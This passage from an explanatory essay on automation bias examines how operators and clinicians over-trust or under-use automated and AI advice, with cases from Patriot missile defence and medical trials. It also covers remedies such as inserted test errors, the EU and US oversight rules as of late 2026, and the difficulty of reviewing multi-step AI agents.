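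The Army afterwards accepted that Patriot could be wrong. It added oversight to the firing decision and taught crews how to question the system's classifications. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was not much longer, that soldiers still left the job before they mastered it, and that similar mistakes still occurred in operational tests, particularly when events departed from the script. He does not want to abolish the automatic mode, since a crew that distrusted the system and intervened too often would be overwhelmed in a mass missile attack.

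### Two errors, and who makes them

Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error, a distinction that *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) credits to the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues. An error of commission is acting on a wrong output, as the Patriot crews did. An error of omission is missing something because the system did not flag it.

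In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students fly a simulated aircraft with gauges that were always right. Some students also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

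Requiring approval can prevent only errors of commission, in which a person acts on a wrong recommendation. Someone who approves targets sees only those the system proposes, not the missile it failed to detect or the warning note it did not retrieve. To catch omissions, somebody has to search the evidence independently of the system.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) is the largest study in a military setting. Horowitz and Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task, with advice from either a human or an AI aid described as highly competent or less competent. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Over-reliance appeared among those who knew a little and levelled off among those who knew most. However, the participants were members of the public with no professional experience of identifying targets.

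Professionals may be less prone to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of the bias and four without. Many of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task and good reason to finish quickly. The other four all tested experts on tasks that fitted their work. When experts doing their own kind of work did show the bias, it was much weaker.

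### Doctors who get wrong advice

The best experiments on professionals come from medicine, and they suggest that expertise only partly protects against automation bias. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI estimate and could revise their own. The experts switched to the AI's side of a 25% threshold in only 67 of 560 assessments with AI. Of these switches, 29 corrected an error and 38 replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one.

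Those 38 cases are 7% of the 560 assessments. This figure understates the risk from a wrong output, because the total includes cases where the AI was right and cases where the expert was already wrong. Time pressure did not change how often experts gave up a correct answer, but the resulting errors appeared larger.

Stronger evidence comes from trials in which researchers planted the errors. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave 457 clinicians short case histories of patients with acute breathing failure. Without AI predictions, the clinicians were 73% accurate. Their accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased AI model. Some also saw X-rays highlighted to show what the model had based its predictions on. This should have exposed the bias, but accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the difference between the two drops could be due to chance.

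*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar trial with a language model. Forty-four doctors in Pakistan each diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. If the whole loss came from the three altered cases, it averaged about 28 points on those cases. All the doctors had taken 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically.

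Some deference to AI advice may have little to do with its coming from a machine. According to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, Gaube and colleagues gave clinicians the same wrong advice and varied only whether it appeared to come from an AI or a human expert. The label didn't affect the clinicians' accuracy. A trusted colleague's report can therefore mislead a reader just as a chatbot's can, although a chatbot can produce far more reports in a day.

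### Good advice that nobody uses

People also reject correct advice. *AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark of AI second opinions in medicine, describes a randomised trial of 50 doctors by Goh and colleagues (2024), in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve diagnoses. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% and those with ordinary reference material scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors who had the model must have left much of its knowledge unused, but some may have asked it poor questions and never seen the right answer, rather than rejecting it.

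Later trials were more encouraging. In a 2025 trial, doctors with GPT-4 made better treatment decisions but took longer. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, AI improved diagnosis whether doctors saw its output before or after forming their own opinion. Doctors with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone in either trial.

Frequent false alarms are a common cause of this second problem, according to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of AI models that check software for security flaws. A general warning to be sceptical may reduce useful corrections as well as errors. In the pathology experiment, experts who ignored the AI altogether would have avoided 38 mistakes but left 29 others uncorrected.

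### What merging hides from the operator

A fused output is harder to judge than a single reading because the system has already removed the disagreement. With the two radars from the start, whose errors are 2 km and 1 km, all of these pairs of readings give the operator exactly the same result:

| Radar A | Radar B | Fused distance | Stated error | Conflict score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 116 km | 116 km | 116 km | 0.89 km | 0 |
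| 112 km | 117 km | 116 km | 0.89 km | 5 |
| 100 km | 120 km | 116 km | 0.89 km | 80 |
| 80 km | 125 km | 116 km | 0.89 km | 405 |

The first two rows are unremarkable. In the last two, something is badly wrong, but an operator who sees only "116 km, give or take 0.89" can't tell, however attentive or well trained. The conflict score alone would reveal the problem, and the computer has already calculated everything needed to display that score.

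Text often has no such score to display. A summary that gives the bridge's limit as 44 tonnes reads the same whether every page agreed or the model discarded a page that gave 18 tonnes. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) adds that language models' fluent explanations make their advice more credible.

According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can increase over-reliance on AI, but they reduce it when checking the AI's output is easy compared with solving the problem alone. A reader given a paragraph of reasoning about the bridge would still have to find the pages to check it. A link to the notice, with its date and the sentence about 18 tonnes, would let the reader check in seconds.

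### Remedies and how good the evidence is

Showing the discarded page is therefore an obvious remedy, but the evidence for it is mostly indirect. Jabbour's trial suggests that extra information does not automatically help. The X-rays showed the areas the model had relied on, but clinicians had to work out why those were the wrong areas. A dissenting source gives the alternative directly, so it should be easier to use, but this needs testing with people who have real deadlines and dozens of outputs to read.

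The evidence is better for showing operators how far they can trust a system at the moment. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) tested pilots in a simulator with an aid that advised them on ice building up on the aircraft. Pilots who saw a continuously updated display of the aid's confidence stalled less often and were more likely to reverse a wrong response. The display gave one confidence figure for the whole aid, whereas the crew of USS Gettysburg needed to know which inputs had failed. But that information is simpler, and a label such as "IFF down" is easier for an operator to use than a percentage.

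Asking for the person's judgement first is the best-known form of cognitive forcing, a set of measures that make people think before they accept advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested such measures on 199 participants in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They reduced over-reliance on wrong AI advice more than simple explanations did, but people liked them less. Asking first does not always work. The pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* had also given their own estimates first, and they still abandoned a correct one 38 times.

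Even so, an initial judgement leaves a record of any disagreement with the machine. Software can compare the two answers and, if they differ, hold the action until a third person or another source settles the matter. The person must form the initial judgement from the original inputs, because a fused track is already the machine's answer, even before the machine labels it.

To keep screeners attentive, airport security sometimes inserts the image of a weapon into the X-ray of a real bag, then tells the screener it was a test. This makes targets less rare. In later experiments by Wolfe and colleagues, short bursts of practice with frequent targets and feedback reduced misses afterwards.

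Inserted errors also measure what share of errors a reviewer catches, which is hard to learn otherwise. If a reviewer handles 40 outputs a day and one in 1,000 is wrong, a real error comes up about every 25 working days, and collecting 100 would take ten years. If the software inserts one known error per day, collecting 100 takes five months. If the reviewer catches 70 of these, the true catch rate probably lies between about 60% and 79%. The reviewer may become more alert to planted errors than to real ones, especially if the planted ones look artificial.

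Planted errors can test whether supervisors are checking the merged evidence, but the software must remove every one before anyone acts on it. At NORAD in 1979, test data reached the live screens and set off an alert, so planting errors suits a queue of written reports much better than a missile battery in combat.

Training works best when people experience the system's failure. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 people run a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the aid fail during training later checked its advice more thoroughly, but they were still at risk of following wrong advice. This result fits Hawley's recommendation to train crews on "tough cases". The doctors in Qazi's trial had been taught about AI's limits, yet wrong recommendations still misled them, which is a reason to expect little from a slide warning people about automation bias.

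If an organisation could adopt only one of these measures, inserted errors would have the advantage of showing whether any of the others worked. They take some care to set up, but without them the organisation has to guess how attentive its reviewers are.

### The rules in December 2026

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on it too much, which the Act calls automation bias. Another article requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

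These duties do not apply yet because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July, postponed them. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the rules for listed high-risk uses will apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. The rules were delayed by 16 and 12 months, partly because the bodies writing the technical standards had missed two deadlines. They published the first standard, on quality management, only in October 2026.

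The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so Article 14 would not have covered any of the weapons or intelligence cases here even if it had applied. Article 14 will matter for hospitals, employers and police forces. Its emphasis on awareness looks weak given the medical trials, but the duty to make oversight effective could support stronger measures, such as showing the original sources. For some systems that identify people remotely, such as by face, the Act requires two people to verify a match separately, but if both see only the same merged score, its errors will affect both checks.

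In the United States, the main rule is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and last updated in 2023. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and to have interfaces that trained operators can readily understand and that show the system's status. It does not set a minimum review time or define what level of judgement is appropriate. Hawley describes the same weakness in the older requirement for "positive human control" of missile defences, which officials regarded as met if there was "a warm body" at the console.

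A program such as Maven, which recommends targets to people, is a harder case because the directive focuses on weapons. *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, June 2026) reported on proposals to govern decision-support systems as well. A directive is also easier to change than a law. The executive branch can reinterpret, waive or revise it without Congress, as one analyst told Small Wars Journal (2026).

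The advocacy group ARI's *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026) argues that federal law does not clearly stop AI weapons from killing people without real human control. In July, three members of the House introduced a bill to legally require human judgement over lethal force (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Beyer, Barrett, Jacobs Introduce Bipartisan Legislation Requiring Human Control Over Autonomous Weapons*, 2026). On 22 October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) was still urging Congress to put safeguards into the annual defence bill. No such requirement appears to have become law by early December.

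### Review time and the approval button

On 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told it that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control" (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). She said that in Ukraine AI had shortened decisions from hours to minutes, and that the person who makes the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge a recommendation. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs Machine* describes a larger change in Ukraine, from days to minutes between detecting a target and firing at it.

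Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA warned that such speed makes it hard to establish whether any real human judgement preceded a strike. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, wanted policymakers to consider how a system fails in a particular environment and whether investigators can reconstruct its recommendation afterwards, as well as how autonomous it is.

If all 1,000 targets from the first day of the war in Iran had to be approved that day, one desk staffed around the clock would have 86 seconds for each target, and ten desks splitting the work would have about 14 minutes. They would have more time if some of the targets had been approved before the war.

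Defenders of human approval can point to successes. Petrov did not confirm the Soviet warning, a Patriot battery south of Karbala held its fire to look at the flight data, and officials stopped the boarding of the Chinese ship. But *Meaning-less Human Control* examines the operator's role in the shootdowns of Iran Air 655 and PS752 and in the Patriot losses, and argues that operators can keep formal control of a weapon without the understanding or time to exercise it. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) similarly argues that automation bias and opaque systems weaken a commander's ability to apply the laws of war.

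It is possible to say more exactly when approval is a formality. Let $p$ be the share of outputs that are wrong, $h$ the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer rejects, and $f$ the share of right outputs that the reviewer rejects. The share of approved outputs that are wrong is then

$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{approved}) = \frac{p(1-h)}{p(1-h) + (1-p)(1-f)}$$

If $h$ equals $f$, this is just $p$, so approved outputs are no safer than the rest. The table assumes that 5% of outputs are wrong:

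| Wrong outputs rejected | Right outputs rejected | All outputs approved | Errors among approved outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 5% | 92% | 1.6% |
| 30% | 5% | 94% | 3.7% |
| 5% | 5% | 95% | 5.0% |

The first and last reviewers have nearly the same approval rates, although the first removes most of the errors and the last does not reduce the risk at all. A signature on every decision, and even a reasonable number of refusals, therefore doesn't show that anyone was checking. The organisation needs to know $h$, which it can measure by inserting errors.

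Human approval can be more than a formality, but it doesn't by itself make a system safe. In the successful cases, people had or took the time to look at evidence other than the merged output, and were prepared to disbelieve the system. An approver without those advantages adds little safety and may mainly serve to take the blame. The Army's inquiry recommended a reprimand for the officer who had ordered the Patriot launchers to ready status. Hawley thought this unwarranted because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

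### Agents that take many steps between approvals

A Patriot crew approves one shot at a time, but an AI agent may take dozens of steps before anyone checks its work, and its final report merges everything it has read and done. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* warns that an agent's mistaken judgement may carry through execution, evaluation and re-planning.

Suppose the haulage firm's agent takes 50 steps to plan a route, and each has a 1% chance of introducing an error that nothing later corrects. The chance of at least one such error is

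$$1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 39\%$$

If a person had to approve every step, 20 routes a day would require 1,000 approvals. At 30 seconds each, they would take more than eight hours, and about 990 of them would be for steps with nothing wrong. The person would be looking for rare errors, like the people who missed 30% of the rare tools, but with less time to look.

Reviewing a random sample takes less work, but it suits recurring errors, such as a constant offset, and is poor at finding a one-off mistake. If the reviewer opens five of the 50 steps, the chance that these include a single faulty step is 10%. If ten of the steps contain database values in the wrong units, the chance that at least one is in the sample rises to 69%. The reviewer still has to recognise the fault.

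An early mistake can also be harder to catch later. If the agent picks the wrong bridge at step 3, every later search may return accurate information about that bridge. The final report will be consistent, and its sources will support the agent's claims. A person who approves only the finished route has to notice one wrong name among many correct details. The same person could check the choice at step 3 in a few seconds if the screen showed a map and the names of the other candidates.

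Having a second AI model handle approvals saves human time but brings back the problem of shared errors. Models can also defer to false information, as doctors do. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* had agents commit to an answer about a medical image before giving them a false finding. Whether they gave up a correct answer depended on where the finding came from and how it reached them.

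Human attention, like independent checks, is better saved for steps that nobody can undo and steps that determine what the task is about, such as the choice of bridge. Before an irreversible step, the agent should have to stop and show the sources it relied on, any it rejected and any searches that failed.
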